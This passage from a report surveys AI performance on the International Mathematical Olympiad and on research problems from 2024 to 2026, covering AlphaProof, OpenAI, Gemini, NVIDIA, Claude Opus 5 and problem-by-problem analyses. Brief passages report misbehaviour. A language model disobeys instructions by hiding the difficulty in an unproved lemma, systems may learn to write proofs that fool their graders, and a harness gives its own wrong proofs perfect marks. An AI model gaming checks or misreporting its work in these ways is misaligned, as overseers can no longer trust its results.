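AlphaProof can work only on questions that someone can state in Lean, using definitions that Lean already has or that someone adds. It also needs a way to check each attempt. Much of mathematics meets these conditions in principle, but most other work does not, because no program can check a diagnosis or a business plan the way Lean checks a proof.

Within those bounds, the method can solve more than one kind of problem. Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on the Putnam, a contest for university students. With the largest compute budget, it solved 64.3% of the problems in analysis and 38.9% of those in linear algebra, two subjects the IMO doesn't cover. These results are better evidence of breadth than the silver-medal score, although Putnam problems also have short statements and known solutions.

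AlphaProof's learning method is more general than the trained system. The AlphaZero approach has worked for chess, Go and Lean proofs, but only after separate training for each, and AlphaProof cannot play chess. Test-time learning is somewhat closer to what Chollet means by intelligence, because the system learns to solve a problem it could not solve before. But Chollet's measure also accounts for how much practice this takes, and millions of variants for one problem is a lot of practice.

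Nature Asia reports that the Nature paper acknowledges limitations on other kinds of difficult problems and leaves them to future research. Combinatorics is the obvious weakness. These problems may need a new idea tailored to each one, as Christiano had expected, or Lean may be an awkward language for them, as the trouble with the snail problem suggests. The contest result alone cannot show which explanation is right.

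### AlphaProof on research problems

Lean users disagreed in 2024 about whether work like AlphaProof would help with research. Buzzard thought it would not, because IMO problems can be solved with a small list of techniques, and in Buzzard's own field Lean lacked the definitions even to state the interesting conjectures. Morrison was more hopeful, because mathematicians often suspect that some small statement is true and would make progress if they knew. A machine that could sometimes confirm such statements would therefore be useful even if nobody could follow its proofs.

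Two years later, DeepMind tried something close to Morrison's idea. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, in which a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, outlines a Lean proof and leaves gaps. The model can pass the gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. The full system solved 9 of 353 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. The work appeared in *Science* in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *AlphaProof Nexus* (2026).

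One of the nine problems, open since 1996, shows how the language model and AlphaProof divide the work. Take every sum of a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem was to determine whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to *N* for all large *N*. They don't. In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, AlphaProof proved three of four intermediate claims in ten minutes but failed on the fourth, which contained the real difficulty. The language model broke that claim into smaller lemmas, and after some further revisions AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

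AlphaProof contributed modestly to these successes. When the team ran it alone, in its plain search mode, it solved none of the nine problems. Test-time learning might have done better, but the team doesn't report trying it. A much simpler agent, in which the same language model wrote Lean proofs and used error messages to revise them, solved all nine without AlphaProof, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. Several of the nine are combinatorial, and the simpler agent solved them in Lean, so Lean itself did not prevent AlphaProof from solving those.

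The team's list of limits partly supports Buzzard's doubts. Most successes came in areas where Lean's library is mature and a task splits into manageable pieces. As of May 2026, most Erdős problems remained out of reach, as did problems that need extensive new theory. In failed attempts, the language model often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the goal, even when instructed not to. When the team planned the work, simpler agents were doing poorly on contest benchmarks, so it chose the elaborate design. It attributes the simple agent's later success to better language models and Lean's feedback, and expects the elaborate design's advantage to shrink further.

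## The natural-language gold medals of 2025 and the perfect scores of 2026

In July 2025, OpenAI's experimental model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both worked from the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. They didn't need days of computing or people to translate the problems into a formal language, as AlphaProof had. According to Scientific American, only 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher, five of them with full marks.

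### Who marked the proofs

IMO coordinators marked Google's solutions by the criteria they used for the students. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. According to a note at the end of the announcement, the IMO confirmed the answers but did not review the system behind them. Dolinar said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that the IMO could not validate what methods the companies used, how much computing they used, whether people had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced.

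OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark each of its proofs. Marks from judges whom a company picks and pays offer weaker assurance than official ones, but OpenAI also posted the proofs unedited, so anyone could check them. The proofs were hard to read. Alex Wei called their style "a little atrocious" in the Sequoia Capital podcast, and the team considered having ChatGPT rewrite them before publication but decided against it. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a clean proof along expected lines is quick to mark, but with a messy one, coordinators have to work out whether the argument holds and how many points to deduct for each gap. OpenAI's score was exactly on the gold threshold, so losing one more point would have meant silver.

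Good marking also can't show how a company obtained its proofs. Neither OpenAI nor Google disclosed how much computing power it used. The coordinator wanted to see the exact prompts, because a few added words can make a problem much easier. If the number 6 appeared anywhere in the prompt for problem 4, the coordinator would call that cheating. At OpenAI, Sheryl Hsu kept the system running while Wei read its partial progress and checked the proofs by hand. Nothing suggests that they intervened, but outsiders have to rely on the team's account.

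The companies also disagreed over when to announce. *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, explains that the IMO certified the results of the companies that cooperated with it and asked them to publish on 28 July. OpenAI was not among them and announced on 19 July. Noam Brown, the third member of its team, said that an IMO board member had asked only that they wait until after the award ceremony, which they did. Google published on 21 July with the IMO's permission. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, said that Google had respected the board's original request to let the experts finish checking and the students enjoy their success first. The dispute was mostly about manners, but OpenAI's decision not to cooperate with the IMO explains why only Google's score is official. Brown said that the IMO had invited OpenAI to a Lean version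 of the contest about two months earlier, that OpenAI had declined, and that nobody had offered it a natural-language version.

### Training on proofs that no program can mark

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt. For the American contest AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a program can compare each answer with the correct one. AlphaProof got its scores from Lean. A prose proof may run to ten pages, and no simple program can check whether it is correct.

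Wei's early evidence that the project might work was progress on such hard-to-verify tasks, and Hsu says the team had to learn, among other things, to grade "outputs that aren't single answers". They have not disclosed what graded the outputs during training. Other language models can do the grading, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chip company NVIDIA that learned this way. The risk is that the system learns to write proofs that convince the grader, whether or not they are correct.

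Both companies also increased test-time compute. OpenAI went from minutes of reasoning per problem to hours and ran many lines of reasoning in parallel, though Brown would not explain how the lines interacted. In Google's version, called "parallel thinking", Gemini explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before it answers.

A simple calculation shows how much easier the contest becomes when, as in Tao's example, a team can submit the best of several solutions. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

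1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 32, this is about 97%. The true gain is smaller because real attempts by one model are not independent and tend to share blind spots. The system also has to recognise the right proof among the wrong ones. In a single encouraging case, OpenAI's model used a lot of computing on problem 6 and then returned "no answer" instead of a plausible but wrong proof. This pleased Wei and Brown, because mathematicians had complained to Brown about convincing wrong answers from earlier models.

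Google gave this version of Gemini some preparation specifically for mathematics. It trained the model with reinforcement learning on data about multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving, gave it access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general tips on IMO problems to its instructions. Students prepare in much the same way, often for years, but they can't consult a collection of solutions during the exam. Google did not say in its announcement whether Gemini could.

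### The claim of general-purpose methods

OpenAI made a stronger claim than Google, saying that its model was a general reasoning model that nobody had built for the IMO. Brown and Wei had previously worked on programs that played poker and the board game Diplomacy, each of which took years and could do only one thing. This time they wanted techniques that would work elsewhere. Brown said the main ones were for longer thinking, tasks that are hard to mark and parallel computing, and that OpenAI had already used all of them in other systems or planned to. The size of the project fits this account. Three people did most of the final work in about two months, using the same infrastructure as the company's other models.

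However, a model trained with general methods can have had a lot of specialised practice. Brown also said that OpenAI had collected, curated and trained on high-quality mathematical data, and outsiders don't know how much. The claim of generality is therefore easier to believe about the training techniques than about the training data.

Wei chose mathematics partly because people readily agree about proofs, and even the techniques might depend on that agreement. A method that learns well from grades on proofs may do worse in fields where grades are unreliable.

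In the summer of 2025, Wei's hope that the methods would work in other fields was still untested. Hsu told Scientific American that the new abilities were not in GPT-5, the company's next release, and that colleagues were beginning to apply them outside mathematics. Generality was a reasonable design goal, but the gold-medal score did not measure it.

### Gold from released models and from Lean

Publicly available models did much worse at first. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark that tests models on new competitions as soon as they appear, found GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the strongest overall, but models scored below 40% (less than 17 points) on the 2025 IMO.

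In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang put the same three models in a harness. The model writes a proof, checks it under a different prompt, revises it to address the problems found, and repeats the process. With each of the three models, this reached the gold-medal threshold of 35 points. Checking and revising roughly doubled the models' scores without any retraining.

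There are two reasons to discount this a little. Huang and Yang worked after the problems had become public, so they could adjust their prompts to suit them, which the terms of Christiano's bet would have ruled out. GPT-5 was also released after the contest and might have been trained on solutions, so Huang and Yang vouch only for earlier models being free of contamination. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 don't have that problem, and the prompts are not specific to one model.

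Harmonic, a company that develops AI for formal mathematics, used a more specialised system called Aristotle, which combined a search for Lean proofs with informal reasoning and a separate geometry solver. Aristotle also solved five of the six problems. Lean's check removes most of the doubt about marking.

A gold-medal score in 2025 was therefore weak evidence of a general system, since a specialised Lean prover could earn one too. Huang and Yang's result is more informative about training, because it showed that anyone with access to a good released model could reach gold without further olympiad training. This makes OpenAI's claim about its methods more plausible, although the developers of the released models had presumably already trained them on plenty of mathematics.

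### The official results of 2026

The 2026 contest in Shanghai had 666 students from 117 teams, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Seven students earned a perfect score of 42, as did two Chinese AI systems, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0 from Xiaohongshu, the social media company known in English as RedNote.

According to an AFP report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human intervention during the test and that the IMO's organisers graded the submissions. Grading by the organisers fixes the main weakness of OpenAI's 2025 result, its privately arranged marking, and the ban on intervention addresses the concern about human help, at least in principle.

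Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, adds that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of three models in its family and that Xiaohongshu planned to release it openly. A perfect score evidently didn't require the company's largest model, but it may still have required a lot of computing, because a light model can make thousands of attempts.

### What a gold cost NVIDIA

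NVIDIA also entered officially and scored 30, one point above the gold threshold. Its system is by far the best documented of the official entries, because Moshkov and colleagues published the training data, the code, the proofs and an account of the computing.

The system uses three versions of an open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, without Lean, tools or internet access. It begins each problem with 384 attempts, using eight prompts that call for different strategies, such as proving lemmas first or searching for counterexamples. Two of the versions then mark every proof eight times each, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 marks are perfect. If no proof qualifies, it takes up to 16 of the best, attaches the markers' criticisms and generates 192 revisions, repeating this process for up to eight rounds. A larger panel chooses which proof to submit.

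The next table shows how much work the system had done on each problem by the time it produced the proof it later submitted. A token is a word or part of a word, and a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.

| Problem | Points | Tokens generated | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.6 million | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 227 million | 479 |
| 3 | 1 | 106 million | 241 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 million | 43 |
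| 5 | 7 | 36 million | 77 |
| 6 | 1 | 312 million | 613 |

The whole run, including searches that the team let continue until the end of a round or session, used 2.31 billion tokens and about 4,800 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 530 chips working for the full nine hours. The four correct proofs were ready within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions. The time limit, which severely constrains students, barely affected the system on these problems because it could do so much work in parallel.

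More time helped little with the other two problems. The team left the system running on problem 6 after the deadline, and after nearly eight and a half hours it produced a better attempt. Independent mathematicians, who did not have the official marking scheme, gave that attempt 4 points out of 7. The system's attempt at problem 3 did not improve.

NVIDIA's data also show why picking the right proof is so difficult. The team tested different markers on 300 proofs, using a jury of three other companies' models to decide which were correct. The general version of Nemotron on its own accepted 32% of the wrong proofs and rejected 23% of the right ones. The panel used in the contest accepted only 1% of the wrong ones, but rejected 81% of the right ones. Suppose that one candidate in ten is right and that these rates hold. Then the proportion of accepted proofs that are right is

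- 0.1 × 0.77 / (0.1 × 0.77 + 0.9 × 0.32) ≈ 21% for the general version,
- 0.1 × 0.19 / (0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.011) ≈ 66% for the panel.

NVIDIA chose the very strict panel because accepting a bad proof ends the search, while rejecting a good one usually just delays the system, which can revise the proof or submit it later.

Even so, the models could all make the same mistake. At the deadline, the system's own markers and the outside jury both scored it at roughly 32 points, which was two points too high because both gave too much credit to flawed proofs on problems 3 and 6. This is a good reason to be wary of any olympiad score that comes only from AI judges.

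### How much special training added

Two of NVIDIA's three versions were trained further for proofs, one on about 415,000 examples of writing, revising and marking proofs, and the other by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems. The team ran each version alone on 30 test problems worth 210 points in total, and the jury of outside models marked the answers.

After the full search, the general version scored 162, the version trained on examples scored 165, and the version with reinforcement learning scored 180. All three together scored 188. The extra training added at most 18 points to a single version's score, or about 9% of the total. It made a far larger difference early on. After one round, the general version's accepted proofs were worth 34 points, compared with 70 for the version trained on examples.

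Special training helped the model find good proofs early, and repeated checking and revision made up most of the difference. The comparison is slightly unfair to the general version because the team selected the test problems by how that version had done in a preliminary run, and included ten that it had failed to solve. But 30 points is only just enough for gold, so even a modest gain could have decided the medal.

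### Perfect scores from released models

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, a general model it sells for programming, office work and other uses, without a harness. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports a score of 42 on the 2026 exam. Its training data ended in May, two months before the contest. Anthropic gave the model each problem with an instruction to write a rigorous, self-contained proof, and allowed no tools. Each attempt had a limit of 256,000 tokens, less than a twentieth of what NVIDIA's system generated on its easiest problem.

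Opus 5 wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems. A panel of three AI models, two of them Anthropic's own, judged all 24 correct. Human experts then marked one solution to each problem and gave all six full marks. Anthropic had specified these six beforehand, so it could not show the experts only its best proofs. One of the 24 attempts ran out of tokens, and Anthropic repeated it at a lower effort setting, which was a minor flaw in the test.

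Four attempts at each problem give some evidence of reliability, which a single score does not. If every attempt had the same chance *q* of success, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be *q*<sup>24</sup>. This falls below 5% when *q* is less than about 0.88, so a much lower average success rate would be hard to reconcile with the result. But the problems were not equally hard. For a single problem with four attempts, *q*<sup>4</sup> falls below 5% only when *q* is less than 0.47, so Opus 5 could still fail the hardest problem nearly half the time. These figures also assume that the AI judges were right about the 18 solutions that no expert marked.

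Other tests also showed that a perfect score was no longer unusual by the summer of 2026. According to The Standard, the investor Deedy Das gave the paper to four AI systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points. He ran the test himself, so it deserves less weight than an official result.

In 2025, the best released models needed a harness to score more than 17 points, and the companies did not release their gold-medal systems. A year later, a model on general sale solved every problem without a harness, so olympiad mathematics no longer requires a dedicated system. This fits OpenAI's hope that such abilities would end up in ordinary products, although Anthropic may have reached them by a different method. It doesn't show that training on mathematics made Opus 5 good at other tasks.

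Harnesses still help models that fall short of a perfect score. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) compares released models on the 2026 olympiad paper, running each in its provider's coding agent and in a new harness, AutoFyn. Every model that had room to improve scored higher in AutoFyn. The harness works in rounds, and each round starts a fresh session with a written record of what has worked and failed so far. It also tests proofs with tools that students don't have. For example, it searches small cases for counterexamples to a claimed bound and checks algebra with a symbolic algebra program. These tests can expose a false step but can't establish that a proof is right. Hasan and colleagues think they are enough for olympiad problems, whose claims are concrete enough to test this way, but that research problems would need a proof checker such as Lean.

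*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that open models also benefit from a harness that repeatedly reviews and revises solutions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, open models trailed GPT-5.6 on most of the four science olympiads tested. With the harness, the open model Kimi K3 earned full marks on the 2026 IMO.

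## Which olympiad problems AI solved and which it missed

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved problem 6, which nearly every student failed to solve. It missed problem 5, which about a third of the students solved completely, according to Epoch AI. A total score doesn't show this pattern, so it helps to look at the problems one by one.

### A difficulty scale made for students

The best-known difficulty ratings for olympiad problems come from Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. His *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) defines ratings in steps of 5, up to 60. The practical maximum is 50 because harder problems don't suit a timed exam.

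| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The easiest problem that could appear at an IMO |
| 15 | Students from the ten strongest countries should solve it comfortably |
| 25 | Medium, and members of strong teams could struggle |
| 35 | The hardest that belongs in the middle of a day's paper |
| 45 | Usually only a handful of students solve it |
| 50 | "Brutal", with perhaps five solvers or fewer |

The MOHS ratings are one expert's opinions, and Chen warns readers not to take them too seriously. In *MOHS was a mistake* (2024), Chen regrets the endless arguments the scale started and advises advanced students to stop using it.

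The ratings also describe difficulty for well-trained students. Chen counts long calculations and easy slips as difficulty, so a problem with no deep idea can still get a high rating. The results of the best-known AI entries in 2024 and 2025 show how loosely the ratings fit machines:

| Problem | 2024 rating | 2024 result | 2025 rating | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Solved | 5 | Solved |
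| 2 | 25 | Solved | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | 45 | Missed | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | 10 | Solved | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | 35 | Missed | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | 40 | Solved | 50 | Missed |

### Reliability or a new ability?

Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI of the 2025 results relies partly on these ratings. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 paper had only one hard problem. It had five problems rated 25 or less and one rated 50. Since 2000, only one other paper had at least five problems rated 25 or less, and only two other problems were rated 50. The 2025 paper therefore had no problems between those ratings, where a new ability would have shown.

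AI had also solved harder problems than those five. Google had announced in May that Gemini Deep Think had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30, and the hardest problem AlphaProof had solved was rated 40. Burnham concludes that the gold medals mainly showed greater reliability. Each system could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs had no logical gaps.

Winning a medal depends heavily on reliability. If a system proves each of five problems with probability *p*, independently, it proves all five with probability *p*<sup>5</sup>, which is 8% for *p* = 0.6 and 59% for *p* = 0.9. A system could therefore go from rarely winning gold to usually winning it without becoming able to solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

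The comparison of ratings is the weaker part of Burnham's argument, because it assumes that problems harder for students are also harder for machines. *MathArena*'s tests of released models contradict this. Each model made four attempts at a problem. In each attempt, it wrote 32 proofs and chose its answer by judging them against each other in a knockout tournament. Problem 3, rated 25, was the only one that any released model solved consistently. None solved problem 1, rated 5. So released models had not managed at least one of the five gold-medal solutions.

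Burnham's reading of the proofs is more persuasive. Apart from the workaround needed for problem 1, the proofs follow the straightforward approaches that people take. Huang and Yang also got five solutions from released models, which suggests that the ability already existed.

### Problem 3 of 2025 and the use of primes

Problem 3 concerns functions *f* that turn positive integers into positive integers. For all *a* and *b*, the number *f*(*a*) must divide

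*b<sup>a</sup>* − *f*(*b*)<sup>*f*(*a*)</sup>.

Contestants had to find the smallest constant *c* such that *f*(*n*) ≤ *cn* for every such function and every *n*. The condition holds for every choice of *a* and *b*, so the natural thing to do is to try useful values. Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, gives a proof that runs as follows:

1. Put *a* = *b* = *n*. Then *f*(*n*) divides *n<sup>n</sup>*, so every prime factor of *f*(*n*) is a factor of *n*. In particular, for a prime *q*, *f*(*q*) is either 1 or a power of *q*.
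2. Suppose *f*(*q*) > 1 for a prime *q*, and put *a* = *q* and *b* = *n*. Fermat's little theorem, which says that *x<sup>q</sup>* and *x* leave the same remainder on division by *q*, shows that *q* divides *n* − *f*(*n*). If this happens for infinitely many primes, then *n* − *f*(*n*) must be 0. So either *f*(*n*) = *n* always, or *f*(*q*) = 1 for all large primes *q*.
3. In the second case, take an odd prime *p* and a large prime *q* that doesn't leave remainder 1 on division by *p*. Putting *a* = *p* and *b* = *q* shows that *f*(*p*) divides *q<sup>p</sup>* − 1. That number is not a multiple of *p*, so *f*(*p*) = 1.
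4. Put *a* = *n* and *b* = *p*. Now *f*(*n*) divides *p<sup>n</sup>* − 1, which is not a multiple of *p*. No odd prime can divide *f*(*n*), so *f*(*n*) is a power of 2.
5. Put *a* = *n* and *b* = 5. The largest power of 2 that divides 5<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 is four times the largest that divides *n*, so *f*(*n*) ≤ 4*n*.

The bound is exact, so *c* = 4. The function that equals 1 at odd numbers, 16 at 4 and 2 at all other even numbers meets the condition, and 16 is 4 × 4.

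The proof for problem 3 needs some standard number theory, but trying primes leads from each step to the next. Chen, who helped mark the problem at the contest, recalls solving it before breakfast in about an hour (writing as vEnhance, 2025, in *IMO 2024 and 2025*), though solving a third or sixth problem in four and a half hours normally takes some luck. Before the contest, Burnham had given a 5% chance that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Language models did solve problem 3, but it was much easier than problem 3 usually is.

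### Problem 6 and the hidden tiling

In problem 6, Matilda places rectangular tiles on a grid of 2025 × 2025 squares. The tiles can't overlap, and every row and every column must have exactly one uncovered square, or hole. What is the smallest number of tiles she needs?

An obvious plan is to put the holes along a diagonal. Each row then needs one strip to the left of its hole and one to the right, except that the first and last rows need only one strip each. For an *n* × *n* grid this makes 2*n* − 2 tiles, or 4048 for Matilda's. It is the best possible for very small grids, but not for a 4 × 4 grid, where five tiles are enough. In this arrangement each letter marks one tile and the dots are holes:

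```
A · C C
A B B ·
· B B E
D D · E
```

Chen gives the true minimum as *n* + 2√*n* − 3, rounded up to a whole number.

| Grid size *n* | Holes on a diagonal | True minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 16 | 12 |
| 16 | 30 | 21 |
| 2025 | 4048 | 2112 |

The 4 × 4 pattern extends to every grid whose side length is a perfect square *k*². The middle holds (*k* − 1)² square tiles of side *k* in a slightly tilted pattern, with one hole between neighbouring tiles. Another 4(*k* − 1) smaller rectangles fill the edges. Since 2025 = 45², Matilda needs 44² + 4 × 44 = 2112 tiles.

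The smallest grids suggest the wrong formula, and the clean pattern appears only when the side length is a perfect square. Trying every arrangement soon becomes hopeless, because even a 16 × 16 grid has 16!, or about 21 trillion, ways to place the holes, each with many possible tilings. Chen notes that the floor of the airport nearest the contest had the right pattern.

The solver must then prove that no arrangement of holes needs fewer tiles. One method is to mark covered squares so that any rectangle containing two of them also contains a hole, which means each marked square needs its own tile. In the 4 × 4 example, five such squares are the top-left, top-right and bottom-left corners, the third square of row 2 and the fourth square of row 3. They show that this arrangement of holes needs at least five tiles, but a proof has to cover every arrangement.

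The shortest known proof uses the Erdős–Szekeres theorem. Let *a* be the length of the longest series of holes that moves steadily right as one reads the rows from top to bottom, and *b* the length of the longest that moves steadily left. The theorem gives *ab* ≥ *n*, so *a* + *b* ≥ 90 when *n* = 2025. In the decisive case one can mark *n* + *a* + *b* − 3 squares, which is at least 2112. A solver therefore needs an unusual tiling, a theorem that the question doesn't hint at, and a way to connect them.

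*Vibe Reasoning* (2025) reports that only six of roughly 600 contestants solved the problem and that no AI system scored a point on it. MathArena's marking scheme gave a point just for a correct 2112-tile construction. Huang and Yang's harness produced a complete but invalid proof that the answer is 4048. The proof marks 2*n* − 2 squares and relies on the false claim that no tile can contain two of them. In the 4 × 4 tiling above, tile B contains two of the six squares that the proof would mark.

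By 2026 an AI system could solve the problem, though only after solutions had become public. *STAR-PólyaMath* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that listed all 2112 rectangular tiles and used a program to check that they cover the required 4,098,600 squares. One of its plans had been to prove that at least 2700 tiles are necessary, but it dropped that plan once the construction passed the check. However, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave ten models four attempts each at the same problem in *ComBench*, and none solved it.

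### Combinatorics and spatial reasoning

All three problems missed in 2024 and 2025 were combinatorics. Such problems often have unfamiliar set-ups, for which standard theorems are little help.

One example is Problem 5 of 2024, the snail problem. A snail must cross a grid of 2024 rows and 2023 columns from top to bottom. One monster hides in every row except the first and last, and no column has more than one. Meeting a monster sends the snail back to the start, but it remembers where the monster was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees success, which is, surprisingly, three.

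On its first attempt, the snail walks along row 2 until it meets that row's monster. If the monster is not at the edge, at least one of the two squares diagonally below it is safe, because row 3 has only one monster. The snail tries to pass on one side on its second attempt and, if necessary, on the other side on its third. It then moves to the square directly below the row 2 monster and walks straight down that column, which has no other monster. If the row 2 monster is at the edge, a more complicated route also works in three attempts.

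The idea fits in a paragraph and needs no advanced mathematics, but Burnham gave the problem to OpenAI's o4-mini-high 100 times without getting a solution. By contrast, AlphaProof solved problem 6 that year with a long case analysis that applied the given property again and again and resembled none of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide. These results suggest that the systems of the time could carry out long arguments more easily than they could find a short, unexpected one.

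Problem 1 of 2025 exposed a weakness in spatial reasoning. It involves covering a triangular array of points, with *n* points on each side, using *n* lines. A person can see that for *n* ≥ 4 one line has to run along a side of the triangle. The boundary has 3(*n* − 1) points, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them, so *n* such lines cover at most 2*n*, which is too few. Removing the side leaves a smaller triangle, and repeating this reduces the problem to *n* = 3.

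Google's and OpenAI's systems reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) counts 1,105 words and symbols in another AI system's proof of this problem, compared with 321 in a human proof. The comparison is rough, since it leaves out the human proof's drawings, which carry part of the argument. The system's proofs of the other four problems it solved were at most about twice as long as the human ones.

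A clumsy proof earns full marks if it is correct, so a model loses points for poor spatial intuition only when it can't solve the problem another way. In geometry it usually can, because language models can use coordinates and pages of equations instead.

Formal geometry had also improved by August 2026. In *MechGeo* (2026), language models translated 43 past IMO geometry problems into Lean and tried to prove them. They proved 29 using their own translations, and the other 14 after experts corrected the translations. The remaining difficulty was therefore in specifying the figures in Lean, not in the proofs. The IMO describes its figures in words, so none of these results shows whether a model can read a diagram.

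### The 2026 paper

The best AI systems can now solve IMO problems of every type. Several solved every problem in 2026, including a hard combinatorics problem. The exam was not easy for students. Of the twelve on the team listed by the British Mathematical Olympiad and the Swiss team, whose results appear in IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), only two solved problem 3 and only one solved problem 6.

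Problem 3 was the kind of problem AI had failed on before. Liu Bang marks up to *n* points on a stick of length 1, and then Xiang Yu marks up to *n* more. They cut the stick at all the marks and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu going first. The task is to find the greatest total length Liu can guarantee himself.

For *n* = 1, Liu should mark the stick in the ratio 1 : 2. If Xiang then halves the longer part, there are three equal pieces and Liu gets two of them, or 2/3 of the stick. In general Liu should use the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which guarantees 2<sup>*n*</sup>/(2<sup>*n*+1</sup> − 1).

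The solver also has to show that Xiang can hold Liu to this amount whatever Liu does. *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026) gives an opening that defeats every version of a tempting strategy, in which Xiang keeps taking the two longest pieces and either halves the longest or cuts from it a part equal to the other.

A strategy that does work compares groups of segments. Liu's marks divide the stick into at most *n* + 1 segments, from which Xiang can form 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> groups, counting the empty one. Each group's total length is between 0 and 1, so two groups must differ in length by at most 1/(2<sup>*n*+1</sup> − 1). After removing any segments they share, Xiang cuts the two groups to match each other and halves the remaining segments. The players' shares then differ by at most that amount.

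Burnham had wanted a problem between the medium ones and the "brutal" one of 2025 that required the same creativity. This problem seems close to that, and the best systems solved it. We can't tell from a full score how they found the idea, but working through cases would have helped little, since the proof must hold for every *n* and every opening.

### What weaker models and single attempts still miss

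Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a test by the maker of a coding agent, gives scores for each problem of the 2026 paper. AI models did the marking, and Cline kept each model's best score on each problem from several attempts, so the figures are generous. Four of the eight models show the pattern:

| Problem | Subject | Median student | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM 5.2 |
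|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number theory | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | Geometry | 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 0 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | Game with triangles | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | Algebra | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | Number theory | 0 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The weaker models lost points on problems 2, 3 and 6, which come from three different subjects and were also the hardest for students. Their failures in 2026 were therefore related more to a problem's difficulty than to its subject. Algebra is the exception, because all four models solved problem 5 even though the median student scored only 2 points on it.

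Better harnesses help with some of these problems but not all. Hasan and colleagues ran three weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2, on the 2026 exam in two harnesses. None solved problem 3 in any of 18 runs, while Claude Fable 5 solved it in both harnesses. NVIDIA's much larger search also failed on problems 3 and 6. However, Kimi K3 earned full marks in the harness from *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, and its solutions included Lean proofs of the two problems on which it lost marks in Cline's test. GPT-5.6 used the same harness to solve all 672 problems in PutnamBench, but these were past Putnam problems that had long been public.

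Zhang and colleagues tested slightly older models on 100 olympiad combinatorics problems. Half of them required the model to construct an object, such as a colouring or a tiling, which a program then checked. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall average, at 65.4%. The strongest models did worst on problems about whether something exists or how to construct it. Kimi K2.6 wrote much weaker proofs than GPT-5.5 but was better at constructing objects when the best of four attempts counted, so the two skills don't always go together. The later GPT-5.6 scored full marks on the 2026 IMO, so 65.4% probably understates what the best models can now do.

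Single attempts were also much less reliable than the headline scores suggested, at least until early 2026. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 hard olympiad-style problems. The model scored 23.8% with one call and 85.7% in a harness that takes the doubtful claims out of a failed proof and tries to both prove and disprove each one in fresh sessions.

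A model that keeps revising a wrong proof can end up with one that its own checker accepts. Dang and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Huang and Yang's harness gave its own solutions perfect marks on 28 of 30 problems, although most of those solutions were completely wrong. By the summer of 2026, though, Claude Opus 5 could earn a perfect IMO score without a harness.

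## How a timed contest problem differs from a research programme

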